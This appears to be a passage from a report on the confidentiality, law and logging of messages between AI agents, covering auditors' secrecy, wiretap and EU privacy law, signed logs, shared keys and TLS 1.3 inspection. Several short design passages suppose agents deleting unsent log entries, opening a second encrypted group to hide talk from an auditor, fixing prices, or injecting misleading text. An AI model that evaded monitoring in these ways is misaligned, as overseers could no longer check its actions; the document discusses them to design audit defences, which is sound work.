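But a duty of confidence doesn't help the people who still can't see the evidence. Brinsa quotes METR's own view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a serious problem for AI safety because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control. Outsiders can't check a verdict just by knowing which method produced it. The hospital's dispute is easier in this respect, because if an auditor both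 sides trust reports that the figure in the message was 50, the hospital can understand the answer without a theory of risk.

An auditor's knowledge can also cause problems even if the auditor leaks nothing. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its researchers can't forget one company's methods when they assess the other. An accounting firm that audited the agents of five oximeter suppliers would know all five price floors. Even careful advice to one supplier might reflect what the firm had learned from another. The firm is supposed to detect cartels, but it could end up running one if it passed prices between the suppliers.

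METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality it uses to contain sensitive information, with the most restricted information available only to the researchers directly involved. These researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only they can see what it writes. METR's list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays. METR also warns staff not to deny having access to a model, since a few denials can reveal which one they do have access to.

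### When the overseer gets hacked

Even an honest overseer can have secrets stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security.

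Those incidents show that thieves take an interest in overseers. A thief who broke into the supplier's auditor might get every client's negotiations, rather than just the supplier's. The incidents don't show that METR is careless, and an organisation that publishes its near-misses may well be safer than one that reports none. METR encrypts certain sensitive documents so that only authorised devices can open them, which is sensible, but its researchers still have to read the plaintext somewhere.

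Article 78's rule about requesting only what is necessary would also suit private auditors, because an overseer can't lose information it never collected. For some questions, a mathematical proof might make reading the messages unnecessary. The supplier of the 500 oximeters could let the auditor read the exchange on a computer in the supplier's office and leave without a copy. But if the supplier later changed its story, the hospital could offer a court only the auditor's account of the messages.

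## Whether privacy law protects messages between agents

If the broker copies the hospital's offer of 84 euros in transit and sells the figure to a rival supplier, it isn't clear that the broker has eavesdropped on anyone, because one model wrote the offer and another read it. A trade-secret claim would depend on how valuable the figure was and how well the hospital had guarded it. Wiretapping laws protect messages regardless of their value, but legislators wrote most of them with human conversations in mind.

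American federal law probably covers the offer. In the European Union, whether the law covers it depends on which service carried it, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have clarified this.

### Messages made only of data

The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 at first protected only what a person could hear and understand. Congress extended it in 1986 to "electronic communications". The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* defines these broadly to include writing, images and "data, or intelligence of any nature" sent by wire, radio or a similar system that affects interstate or foreign commerce. The offer of 84 euros is both writing and data, and the definition does not require a human author or reader.

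The definition excludes messages to pagers that only beep, signals from tracking devices, funds-transfer information that a bank stores, and spoken communications, which are defined separately. A tracking device sends its signal without anybody composing a message. Congress would not have needed to exclude tracking devices if the definition covered only messages from people, so the exclusion suggests that the definition covers other machine messages.

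However, legislators sometimes exclude a thing just to be safe, so the list alone doesn't prove much. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), is better evidence. It counts communications "consisting solely of data" as electronic communications, and its examples of traffic between computers include medical records sent from one hospital to another. It also counts computer-generated voices as electronic communications, so two agents that telephone each other with synthetic speech should have the same protection as two that exchange text.

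A broker accused of wiretapping would probably argue instead that it had not acquired any "contents". The Act forbids acquiring a communication's contents, that is, information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read this as the message someone intended to convey. In 2012 a federal court in California had held that location data an iPhone generated automatically was not contents, because the user had not intended to communicate it. The broker could say that nobody at the hospital intended to communicate 84 either, because the staff set a limit of 90 and the model picked the figure.

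That argument seems weak, because the iPhone's location was a by-product, while making offers is what the hospital's agent is for.

American contract law supports the same conclusion. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, software can form a binding contract for a company if the law attributes the software's action to that company. It would be odd if the offer could bind the hospital but not count as its message. This is still an inference, since none of the rulings discussed here concerned a message with no person at either end.

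Metadata has less protection than the contents of messages. In 1986 Congress removed the identity of the parties and the existence of a communication from the Wiretap Act's definition of "contents". Someone who records only the times at which a hospital's server contacts a broker therefore doesn't intercept anything under the Act, although a separate statute restricts devices that collect addressing data.

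The Act protects messages sent by wire whether or not they are encrypted, but encryption can remove a defence. The Act permits anyone to intercept messages on a system configured to make them "readily accessible to the general public". The Senate Judiciary Committee meant this as an objective test of the system's design. Someone who read the private messages in Moltbook's open database could at least have tried this defence, but it would have had no chance if the database had held only ciphertext.

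### One party's consent

The hospital may read its own agent's messages. The U.S. Code (2023) allows a private person to intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one party has consented beforehand. The hospital can therefore let an auditor read the negotiation, and the supplier can't object under the Wiretap Act. The permission doesn't apply if the interception is meant to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as fraud.

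This assumes that the hospital, and not its software, is the party. The Act's definition of a "person" covers individuals and several kinds of business but not programs, so a court would probably treat the principal as the party. The answer is less clear when a contractor is between the principal and the software. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), a patient had telephoned her dental clinic. The clinic used a support company, Heartland, which used an AI telephone service from RingCentral. The federal court in Illinois didn't decide whether Heartland could consent on the clinic's behalf, because neither side had briefed the question of agency. A small clinic whose contractor runs its purchasing agent would face the same uncertainty.

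The court also repeated an older rule that a participant in a call is a party to it even if the caller meant to reach someone else. An impostor who used a stolen Moltbook token to receive another agent's messages might therefore not be a wiretapper, though laws against fraud and computer misuse would still apply.

### What a broker may do with the offers

The Wiretap Act allows employees of companies that carry messages to intercept communications where this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the company's property. The Senate Judiciary Committee recognised that a provider may have to monitor a stream of transmissions to route them. The Act's definition of an intercepting device also excludes equipment that a provider uses in the ordinary course of its business.

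*Lisota* shows how broadly a court can read that second exception. RingCentral's software transcribed the patient's calls, summarised them and analysed the caller's tone. Courts disagree about whether the exception requires a link between the interception and the service or covers any legitimate business purpose. Judge Lindsay Jenkins found that RingCentral met even the stricter test, because it sold an "AI-powered business communications platform" that couldn't work without listening to calls. She also found that using the calls to improve the software was at least incidental to the service. According to *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* in Becker's, the judge dismissed the case for good in July 2026, after the patient amended her complaint.

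The problem with this reasoning is that a company can widen the exception by advertising a broader product. A broker that sold "AI-powered negotiation insights" would have a better excuse for analysing the hospital's offers than one that only delivered messages. But Jenkins distinguished earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had scanned messages to target advertising, a purpose separate from carrying them. Selling the hospital's offer to a rival supplier seems closer to scanning messages for advertising than to transcribing them.

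An older case, *United States v. Councilman* (2005), is even closer. Prosecutors alleged that Interloc, which gave booksellers email accounts, sought a commercial advantage by copying the messages Amazon sent them. The First Circuit let the prosecution go ahead, holding that a message could still be intercepted while in brief storage along its route. The broker's servers also hold each offer briefly before passing it on.

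### Messages in storage

Once the offer has arrived, the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 as part of the same reform, matters more. It forbids breaking into a communications service to obtain stored messages. It also forbids companies that serve the public from disclosing their customers' messages, with exceptions such as when the sender or recipient consents. The hospital could therefore authorise the broker to give its auditor a copy, but that consent alone wouldn't oblige the broker to do so.

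The Act has separate rules for communication services and for "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. A model provider fits the second description fairly well. The Senate Judiciary Committee had in mind hospitals and other businesses that sent data to someone else's computer for processing, and a hospital does the same when it sends a prompt to a model provider. The protection is narrower if the provider is allowed to use the data for anything beyond storage and processing, so a contract that allows training on prompts could weaken that protection. Applying these categories to model providers is an inference.

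In the United States, the government generally needs a warrant to get stored messages from a provider. The Stored Communications Act allows orders that are easier to get for some older messages, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email. Civil regulators can't get criminal search warrants, which is one reason they usually demand records from the businesses they are investigating.

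### California's rule that everyone must consent

California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires the consent of everyone in a conversation, which makes it attractive to people suing over AI tools that listen to calls. The Ninth Circuit held that a participant can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*. The suits therefore focus on the company that supplied the tool.

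Squire Patton Boggs (2025) explains the two tests that courts use. Under the extension test, the supplier is like the maker of a tape recorder, and isn't liable unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the supplier can be liable if it is able to use the conversation that way, even if it doesn't.

Several courts have chosen the second test. In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, a federal court in northern California first dismissed a complaint about Google's software for Verizon's call centre. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court let an amended version proceed in February 2025 because Google had the capability to use the calls for its own benefit. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a similar ruling in November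 2025 against Invoca, whose software analyses calls to businesses.

The case closest to AI agents is *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.*, from August 2025. ConverseNow's AI assistant takes telephone orders for restaurants, so the software was one side of the conversation. The court still let the customer sue ConverseNow as a third party, because the company allegedly used the calls to improve its product. By the same reasoning, a model provider might be a third party to a negotiation its own model was conducting. A contract that barred the provider from using the text for its own purposes would help its defence.

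These were early rulings, in which the courts had to assume that the complaints were true, and evidence matters more later in a case. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim over a shoe company's online chat because the evidence showed, at most, that an outside vendor could read the messages, not that it had read them in transit. The capability test may therefore help a plaintiff start a case without being enough to win it.

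Courts also disagree about who counts as a participant. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025) describes a decision in favour of Gen Digital, whose browser software needed users' browsing data to check websites. But as *Lisota* noted, another court compared a browser's operator to the telephone company, which carries a call without taking part. A broker for agents could plausibly count as either a participant or a carrier.

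In August 2026, a federal judge allowed wiretap claims to proceed against Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that Otter allegedly kept conversations to develop its own models. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) lists a federal wiretap claim among those that survived. The plaintiffs therefore got further than the dental patient had, possibly because RingCentral carried the calls it analysed, while Otter recorded meetings on other companies' services.

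Giving notice is the obvious remedy, but a vague notice may not be enough. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call would be recorded. She argues that the message didn't tell her that an AI company, SoundHound, was receiving her words for its own use. The hospital's agent could publish a more precise notice in its A2A agent card, naming its model provider and what the provider keeps. No ruling discussed here establishes that the supplier consents because its software read the notice and continued. A consent clause in a contract between the hospital and the supplier would be safer.

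A company would also have to show a different kind of harm. The dental patient could bring her case because secret listening resembles intrusion on a person's private affairs, but American law generally doesn't give corporations a personal right to privacy. Bleicher and Landis report that a court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had actually accessed. The hospital would have a stronger case if it showed that the broker's leak had raised the price it paid.

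California has since narrowed its law slightly. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that the governor signed a bill blocking private suits under one provision. The bill appears to be SB 690, which concerns the collection of addressing data in online tracking, according to Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*. The eavesdropping provisions in the cases above remain.

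### Europe's missing human

Article 5(1) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive (2002) requires member states to protect the confidentiality of communications over public networks and publicly available services. States must prohibit anyone other than the users from tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting those communications without the users' consent, unless the law authorises it. The rule also protects traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when, which the American definition of contents excludes.

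The directive defines a user as a natural person, meaning a human being. It defines a communication more broadly, as information that a finite number of parties exchange through a publicly available electronic communications service. The hospital's offer fits that definition if it travels over an ordinary internet connection. But it is unclear whose consent would count when two programs use the connection. A court could treat the employee who set up the agent as the user, or rely on the directive's aim of also protecting companies that subscribe to such services.

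The European Electronic Communications Code (2018) complicates the broker's position. Since December 2020, its definitions have determined which services the ePrivacy Directive covers. These services include internet access, services that mainly carry signals, and "interpersonal communications services" such as email and messaging apps. Under Recital 17, part of the Code's explanatory introduction, messages involving companies count as interpersonal if a natural person acts for a company or is involved on at least one side. The recital excludes information exchanged between machines.

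A recital guides interpretation but can't override the law's articles. Even so, a broker that serves only autonomous agents has a good argument that it doesn't run an interpersonal service. The hospital could answer that a person was involved because a purchasing manager gave the agent its instructions. The recital doesn't specify how closely a person must be involved. A manager who approves each offer is clearly involved, but it's much harder to decide whether a manager who set a limit of 90 euros last month is.

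The company that provides the internet connection cannot avoid the rules in the same way, because the Code expressly counts transmission services for machine-to-machine traffic as electronic communications services. Someone who taps the hospital's line therefore probably breaches confidentiality, though the broker might not when it reads the same offer on its own server.

### The proposal to cover machines

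In January 2017, the European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive. Recital 12 of the proposal stated that confidentiality should apply to the transmission of machine-to-machine communications. The member states' 2021 version described these as automated transfers between devices or software applications with little or no human involvement, a description that fits messages between two purchasing agents reasonably well.

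The 2021 text treated companies that offer machine-to-machine services on top of a network as customers of the network, with a right to confidentiality, but it was less clear about those companies' duties to their own customers. An A2A broker could have claimed to be such a company.

Parliament and the member states never agreed on a final text. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change the rules on cookies and move some of them into data protection law, but it would leave Article 5(1) in place and would not revive the clause on machines. In January 2026, the Commission also proposed a Digital Networks Act to replace the Code, so the definitions that matter to the broker could still change.

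### Reading the log under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a message that contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, whether or not a human reads it. The name of the supplier's sales manager is personal data, and so is the name of a patient who needs an oximeter, but the oximeter's price of 84 euros isn't.

An operator that reads such messages needs a legal basis. A private hospital would probably rely on its legitimate interest in finding mistakes and leaks. It would have to show that reading the messages was necessary for this purpose, and that the interests of the people named in them didn't outweigh its own. A public hospital can't use that basis for its official tasks, so it would probably need a basis in the law that governs its work. Employees' consent is a poor alternative, because people can rarely refuse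 their employer freely.

Necessity limits how much the hospital may read. To find out whether its agent ordered 50 oximeters or 500, the hospital needs the order and perhaps the messages just before and after it, but not a year of the agent's messages. It could search by order number first and open only the matching conversation. Data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than the purpose requires, also applies before anyone opens the log. If the agent has no reason to tell a supplier about a patient, the hospital should keep the patient's name out of the prompt. Using health data requires a further legal ground in any case.

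People also have a right to know about the processing. The leading case on workplace messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer recorded his messages for about a week in 2007 and confronted him with 45 pages of transcript, including messages to his brother and his fiancée. It then dismissed him for using the company's equipment for private purposes.

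The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect an employee's private life and correspondence. He knew that private use was forbidden, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether his employer had warned him in advance that it might read his messages. The Grand Chamber told national courts to also consider factors such as how much the employer read, whether it had a good reason, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what consequences the employee faced.

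An agent has no private life, so its bargaining over oximeters is much less private than a person's messages to a fiancée. But the same log may contain the instructions that employees gave the agent. A buyer who types "finish this by Thursday, I'm having surgery on Friday" has put health information into the prompt, and the agent might repeat it to the supplier to explain the deadline. The risk is greater with personal assistants such as Alice's calendar agent, whose messages are mostly about Alice. A hospital that plans to read either kind of log should tell its staff beforehand what it records, who can open it and why.

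### The oximeter sale under both systems

The American column below covers only interceptions in the United States, because the Wiretap Act doesn't apply to interceptions abroad. The Act may still cover a European hospital's offers if they pass through an American broker.

| Who reads the offer | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or supplier, in its own log | **Settled:** a party may read its messages. **Inference:** the agent's principal is the party | **Settled:** the GDPR applies to any personal data. **Inference:** confidentiality rules don't stop a company reading its own agent's messages |
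| Hospital's auditor | **Settled:** one party's consent is enough under federal law. **Open:** live reading under California law | **Settled:** the auditor needs a legal basis for any personal data |
| Broker, to deliver the offer | **Settled:** a provider may do what delivery requires | **Settled:** technical storage needed for delivery is allowed |
| Broker, to sell the price | **Inference:** unlawful | **Open:** depends on whether its service counts as interpersonal |
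| Stranger tapping the line | **Inference:** unlawful | **Inference:** unlawful |
| Regulator | **Settled:** it can demand records from companies within its legal powers | **Settled:** the same |

The hospital can close some of the gaps by contract. The supplier could agree that each side may log the negotiation and show it to auditors, and the broker could promise to use the offers only to deliver them. End-to-end encryption would protect the hospital better than the broker's promise, particularly in Europe, where the law on brokers is least certain. It would also let an honest broker show that it could not have used the offers for itself.

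A regulator rarely needs to intercept messages, because it can ask the hospital or the supplier for stored copies. Neither can refuse merely because software wrote them. If the regulator suspects that several suppliers' agents are fixing prices, the hospital's consent won't help with messages it never received. One of the suppliers could consent, perhaps in return for leniency. Otherwise, American prosecutors could ask a judge for a wiretap order in a criminal case. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights addressed the separate question of whether a government may force a company to weaken its encryption.

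Neither wiretap law nor the GDPR guarantees that the hospital can read a message it is entitled to read. If a model provider encrypted the messages as OpenAI does in Codex, wiretap law wouldn't oblige the provider to hand over the text. The GDPR might give the hospital some leverage. A patient can ask the hospital what personal data it holds and who has received it, and a provider that processes data on the hospital's behalf must help the hospital answer. The hospital could hardly give a full answer if its agent had written about the patient in messages that only the provider could decrypt.

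## How an organisation keeps a readable copy of encrypted messages

The hospital is entitled to read what its agent wrote, but it needs a readable copy to do so. Suppose the dispute over 50 or 500 oximeters begins three months after the order. The broker has only ciphertext, the model providers have probably deleted their logs, and the agents' software deleted each message key after using it. Unless the hospital arranged to keep a readable copy, the supplier may have the only one left.

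The hospital could copy messages on the agent's own server, add an auditor's agent to the conversation, send the messages through a gateway that decrypts them, or keep the keys. In each case the hospital chooses who may read the messages, and no government needs a key of its own.

### A copy on the agent's own server

The hospital's server has every outgoing message in plaintext before encrypting it, so it is the easiest place to make a copy:

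1. The model writes an order for 50 oximeters.
2. The hospital's software signs the order with the agent's private key.
3. The software encrypts a copy with the audit department's public key and sends it to a separate log server.
4. Once the log server confirms that it has the copy, the software encrypts the order for the supplier's agent and sends it.

Ordinary software makes this copy, so the model can't shorten it or write the auditors a different version, as it could under the proposal for readable copies in Codex. The software waits for the log server's confirmation, so a full disk there delays orders instead of letting unrecorded ones through. The software also decrypts and logs each incoming message before passing it to the model.

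Only the audit department gains access. The broker still carries ciphertext, and the supplier doesn't have to change anything. But the hospital gives up much of the benefit of forward secrecy, because anyone who stole both the log and the audit department's private key could read years of negotiations.

The method fails if somebody else controls the server. Sophisticated attackers often begin by disabling or evading the security software on a machine, according to *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2024), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST. Souppaya and colleagues advise sending log entries off the machine immediately, because an intruder can delete entries that haven't been sent yet. An agent that can run commands on its own server could do the same damage, so the hospital should run the logging software under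 an account the agent can't control.

A log can also collect data the hospital would rather not keep, such as passwords and patients' names. The digital-rights group EFF points out that a server can remove passwords before it writes a log entry. But a signature covers the whole message, so deleting a password or a name makes the signature check fail. The sender could avoid this by signing a separate fingerprint of each field. An auditor could then verify the quantity in an order even after the hospital had removed the patient's name.

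### Comparing the two sides' copies

A signature lets anyone with the agent's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed that exact text. If someone changes 50 to 500 in the message, the check fails. TLS can't do this for a stored message because, as Chapman explains, it authenticates a connection and not a statement. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* adds that messages often wait in a queue before an agent reads them. Transport encryption no longer protects them by then, so without a signature nobody would notice a change.

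An auditor who has both companies' logs can learn more than either log shows alone:

| Hospital's log | Supplier's log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 50 | Order for 50 with the hospital agent's valid signature | The agent ordered 50, and the mistake came later |
| Order for 50 | Order for 500 with a valid signature | Somebody with the agent's key signed an order for 500 |
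| Order for 50 | Order for 500 with an invalid signature | The supplier's copy is not what the agent signed |
| Nothing | A promise to buy again next year, with a valid signature | The hospital's log is incomplete |
| Order for 50 | Nothing | The supplier deleted the order or never received it, or the hospital invented it afterwards |
| Nothing | Nothing | There was no message, or both sides left it out |

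When the logs conflict, the hospital's own signed copy is weak evidence because the hospital has the key and could have signed a new order for 50 after the dispute began. The supplier's copy is better evidence of what the hospital's agent sent, since the supplier can't forge the hospital's signature.

Signed receipts would settle the case in which only the hospital has the order. The supplier's agent would sign a fingerprint of each message it received and send back the signed fingerprint. The hospital could then prove that the supplier had received an order for 50. The hospital's software could also stop bargaining with an agent that sent no receipts.

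Numbering would help to expose deletions. Chapman's envelopes each have a unique identifier, but the draft recommends random-looking ones, so a missing message leaves no gap. The agents could link the messages instead. If m₇ is the seventh message, its fingerprint would be

h₇ = H(m₇, h₆),

where H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove the seventh message without breaking the link to the eighth. Somebody could still cut messages off the end. To prevent that, both agents would sign the last fingerprint when they finished bargaining.

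Comparing the two logs works because the hospital and the supplier have opposing interests. If two suppliers' agents agreed on a minimum price of 90 euros, both companies would want to delete the message, so matching logs without it would not show that it was never sent. Comparison therefore suits commercial disputes much better than cartel investigations.

### An auditor's agent in the group

The hospital and the supplier could instead let an auditor's agent join their MLS group. The hospital's agent would add it like any other member, with a key package, a change sent to the whole group and a welcome message. From then on, the auditor could decrypt everything both agents send to the group, but not earlier messages. An auditor who joins after the agents have settled on 84 euros therefore won't learn how they reached that figure unless somebody supplies a copy of the earlier messages.

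The hospital can't hide the auditor's addition from the supplier's agent, because an agent that missed the change couldn't read the hospital's next message. But the supplier's staff may not find out. Chapman notes that the membership list an application keeps can differ from the membership of the encrypted group, and that only the latter determines who can decrypt. If the supplier's software shows staff the application's list, the auditor could be missing from it. Even the correct list identifies the auditor only by a public key, so the supplier also needs proof of which firm owns that key.

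The main drawback is that the auditor reads every message, including those unrelated to its job. The hospital can show it the order without the bargaining only if the agents use a separate group for each. Group members can also send messages, so if the auditor's agent were compromised, it could send text meant to mislead the other agents' models. Those agents' software should record messages from the auditor's agent without putting them in a prompt.

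The auditor's key also gives attackers another target. An intruder at an audit firm that had joined 300 groups could read the messages in all 300, whereas breaking into the hospital would expose the hospital's negotiations.

The simplest way for the two agents to defeat this arrangement is to open a second group without the auditor. The auditor would see no warning in the first group, where the agents would just be quiet. But it could look for an order or invoice with a price that nobody had agreed in the first group.

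### A gateway that decrypts

A gateway receives the agent's message over one encrypted connection, decrypts and checks it, and forwards it over another. Unlike a log or a silent auditor, it can stop a mistake before the message leaves the organisation. The hospital's gateway could, for example, block any order above 100 units.

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes a gateway for each organisation's agents. The calling agent presents a credential to the gateway, which exchanges it for one with limited permissions at the other organisation. The credentials distinguish the agent from the person or company it acts for. The gateways should also produce logs or receipts for audited actions, and an optional service shared by the organisations would keep tamper-evident records. A gateway could do some of this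 without reading the messages, but it would almost certainly need to read them to enforce a limit on quantities.

One gateway can cover dozens of agents, including agents from vendors whose own logs are poor. The people who run the gateway gain access to all of those agents' messages. If the hospital and the supplier each run a gateway, the oximeter offer exists as plaintext in two more places.

A gateway can also change the messages it reads. AWS recommends signing messages that pass through intermediaries so the recipient can detect any changes. Under Chapman's draft, however, a recipient must reject an envelope that wasn't signed by the group member who sent it. A gateway that joined the encrypted group in place of the hospital's agent would therefore have to sign the envelopes itself. The supplier could then prove that the hospital sent the order, but not which of its agents wrote it.

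A broken gateway stops every agent behind it. Souppaya and colleagues say that proxies add cost, delay and possible points of failure, and that these problems grow as a system adds layers. The hospital also has to block any other route to the internet, because an agent that connects directly to the supplier avoids both the checks and the log.

### Keys that three of five officers can rebuild

The hospital might not want anyone to read its agents' messages routinely. It could store them encrypted and block access to the decryption key until a dispute arose. If only one person held the key, they could read every message, or leave the hospital with the only copy.

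In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several people. The hospital can use it to divide the key among five officers so that any three of them, but no fewer, can rebuild it. The officers might be the finance director, the head of audit, the data protection officer, the head of IT and an outside lawyer.

Suppose the key is 42. A real key would have dozens of digits, but the method is the same. The software picks two random numbers, say 15 and 7, and uses them in a formula:

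f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x².

It calculates f(1) to f(5), divides each result by 97 and keeps only the remainder. For example, f(2) is 100, which leaves 3.

| Officer | Share |
|---|---|
| 1. Finance director | 64 |
| 2. Head of audit | 3 |
| 3. Data protection officer | 53 |
| 4. Head of IT | 20 |
| 5. Outside lawyer | 1 |

The software then deletes the key and the two random numbers. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three officers can work out where it starts, which is the key. For officers 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

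3 × 64 − 3 × 3 + 53 = 236,

which leaves 42 after division by 97. Officers 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers and get the same answer:

6 × 3 − 8 × 53 + 3 × 20 = −346,

which is 42 more than −4 × 97.

Officers 1 and 2 together learn nothing about the key without the third share. They know 64 and 3, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 96, and each possibility gives a different key, so knowing two shares doesn't make the key any easier to guess.

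There are ten possible groups of three, so the hospital can still open its archive if two officers leave or lose their shares. The rule also makes theft less likely. If a thief had a 5% chance of getting each share in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of getting at least three would be

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%, compared with 5% for a key that one officer kept. The thefts probably wouldn't be independent, though. If all five officers kept their shares on hospital laptops that the same administrator managed, one stolen password might be enough.

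The method also protects the key only while it is in pieces. When three officers rebuild it, the whole key exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it. The hospital can limit the damage by using a new key each month, so that opening March's messages doesn't expose April's. It can also use threshold decryption, in which each officer's computer does part of the decryption and no machine ever has the complete key.

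AWS recommends separate keys for groups of agents that need different levels of trust. The hospital could, for instance, use different keys for equipment purchases and patient appointments. Souppaya and colleagues write that recorded traffic remains at risk until the organisation destroys either the recordings or their keys. A hospital that promises to delete negotiations after five years must therefore find and destroy every copy of either the recordings or the keys.

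### TLS 1.3 and the banks

Banks have already had a similar argument about their own servers. Programs inside a data centre constantly send each other requests, much as agents do, and banks wanted both to encrypt that traffic and to inspect it.

Banks used to read their own encrypted traffic through a feature of older versions of TLS. A server could use one long-term key for all its connections, and the bank gave copies of that key to its monitoring devices. The devices could then decrypt a copy of the traffic without being in its path. TLS 1.3, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2018, removed this method and gave every ordinary new connection forward secrecy.

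TLS 1.3 normally uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two machines agree on a secret while others watch. Both know a public number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends g^a. The server picks b and sends g^b. Each raises what it received to the power of its own secret number, and both get the same result:

(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab).

They keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. With numbers of the right size, somebody who records g^a and g^b can't feasibly work out g^(ab) with today's computers. In ordinary TLS 1.3, the client and server each choose a new secret number for every connection and delete it afterwards.

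Now suppose the server keeps using the same b. In this small example, g is 5, the prime is 23, and the server uses b = 15 on both days:

| Connection | Client's secret a | Client sends | Server sends | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 4 | 19 | 3 |

A monitoring device that has b takes the 8 from Monday's recording, raises it to the power of 15 and gets 2. It does the same with Tuesday's 4 and gets 3. It doesn't need either client's secret number. The final encryption keys also depend on random values from the start of each connection, but those are sent unencrypted, so the device can read them from the recording.

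A thief who steals b can decrypt recorded connections just as the monitoring device does. If the server had deleted Monday's b and used a new one on Tuesday, a thief who stole the new one could not have decrypted Monday's recording. By reusing b, the bank gives up forward secrecy for every connection that uses it until the bank destroys the last copy of b.

### The static-key draft

In July 2017, before TLS 1.3 was final, Green, Droms and colleagues proposed reusing b in this way in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*. A central key manager could send the same key pair to a server and its monitoring devices. Clients would need no new software. Customers' connections would end at the edge of the bank's network, and the reused key would serve only the connections behind it, so customers' browsers would still get forward secrecy on the public internet.

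Green and colleagues considered several alternatives to their method. Exporting a separate key for each connection would mean managing billions of keys in a large company. Gateways at every point would add cost and delay. Logs wouldn't be enough, because programmers can't predict every problem and write a log message for it in the right place. Green and colleagues acknowledged in the draft that their own method deliberately weakened some security properties.

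EFF objected that public websites might adopt the weaker method, by accident or on purpose, and expose billions of people's data to easier snooping. It argued that companies that controlled their servers should log the data there. After much discussion the IETF decided not to standardise the proposal, and the draft expired in January 2018. Housley and Droms (2018) proposed another version, in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, in which the two machines would negotiate access.

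The argument about logs depends a good deal on what the company wants to find. A bank looking for a fault among thousands of programs may not know in advance which detail matters. The hospital does know: it wants the complete text of each message, which its agent's software already has. The number of keys is also less of a problem for the hospital. Suppose its agents conduct 2,000 negotiations a week with 20 messages in each. Storing a 32-byte key for every message would take

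2,000 × 20 × 32 bytes = 1.28 megabytes.

That is less than many photographs.

### ETSI's variant

According to EFF, a financial industry group called BITS then took the idea to ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published its version in October 2018 as "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS. ETSI (2018) described it as "created by industry, for industry" and listed compliance, troubleshooting and attack detection among its uses.

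ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019), the current version, also reuses b, but adds a notice to the server's certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity. The notice contains a fingerprint of the reused key and a readable description of who may receive the key's private half. A client designed to read the notice can display it or refuse the connection. An ordinary TLS 1.3 client ignores the notice and connects as usual.

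ETSI also allows servers to omit the notice if the client's operator has learned about inspection some other way, for example from the terms for using a company's network. That is reasonable when the same company runs the client and the server. When different companies run them, the supplier would have to rely on a sentence in the hospital's terms and conditions to learn about inspection.

In December 2018, the IETF's security directors objected to the protocol, mainly because having "TLS" in its name suggested that the IETF had approved it. They also wrote that the reused key violated the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 (IETF, 2018). ETSI agreed to rename it Enterprise Transport Security, or ETS, but maintained that some industries needed it. The EFF also criticised the protocol's security.

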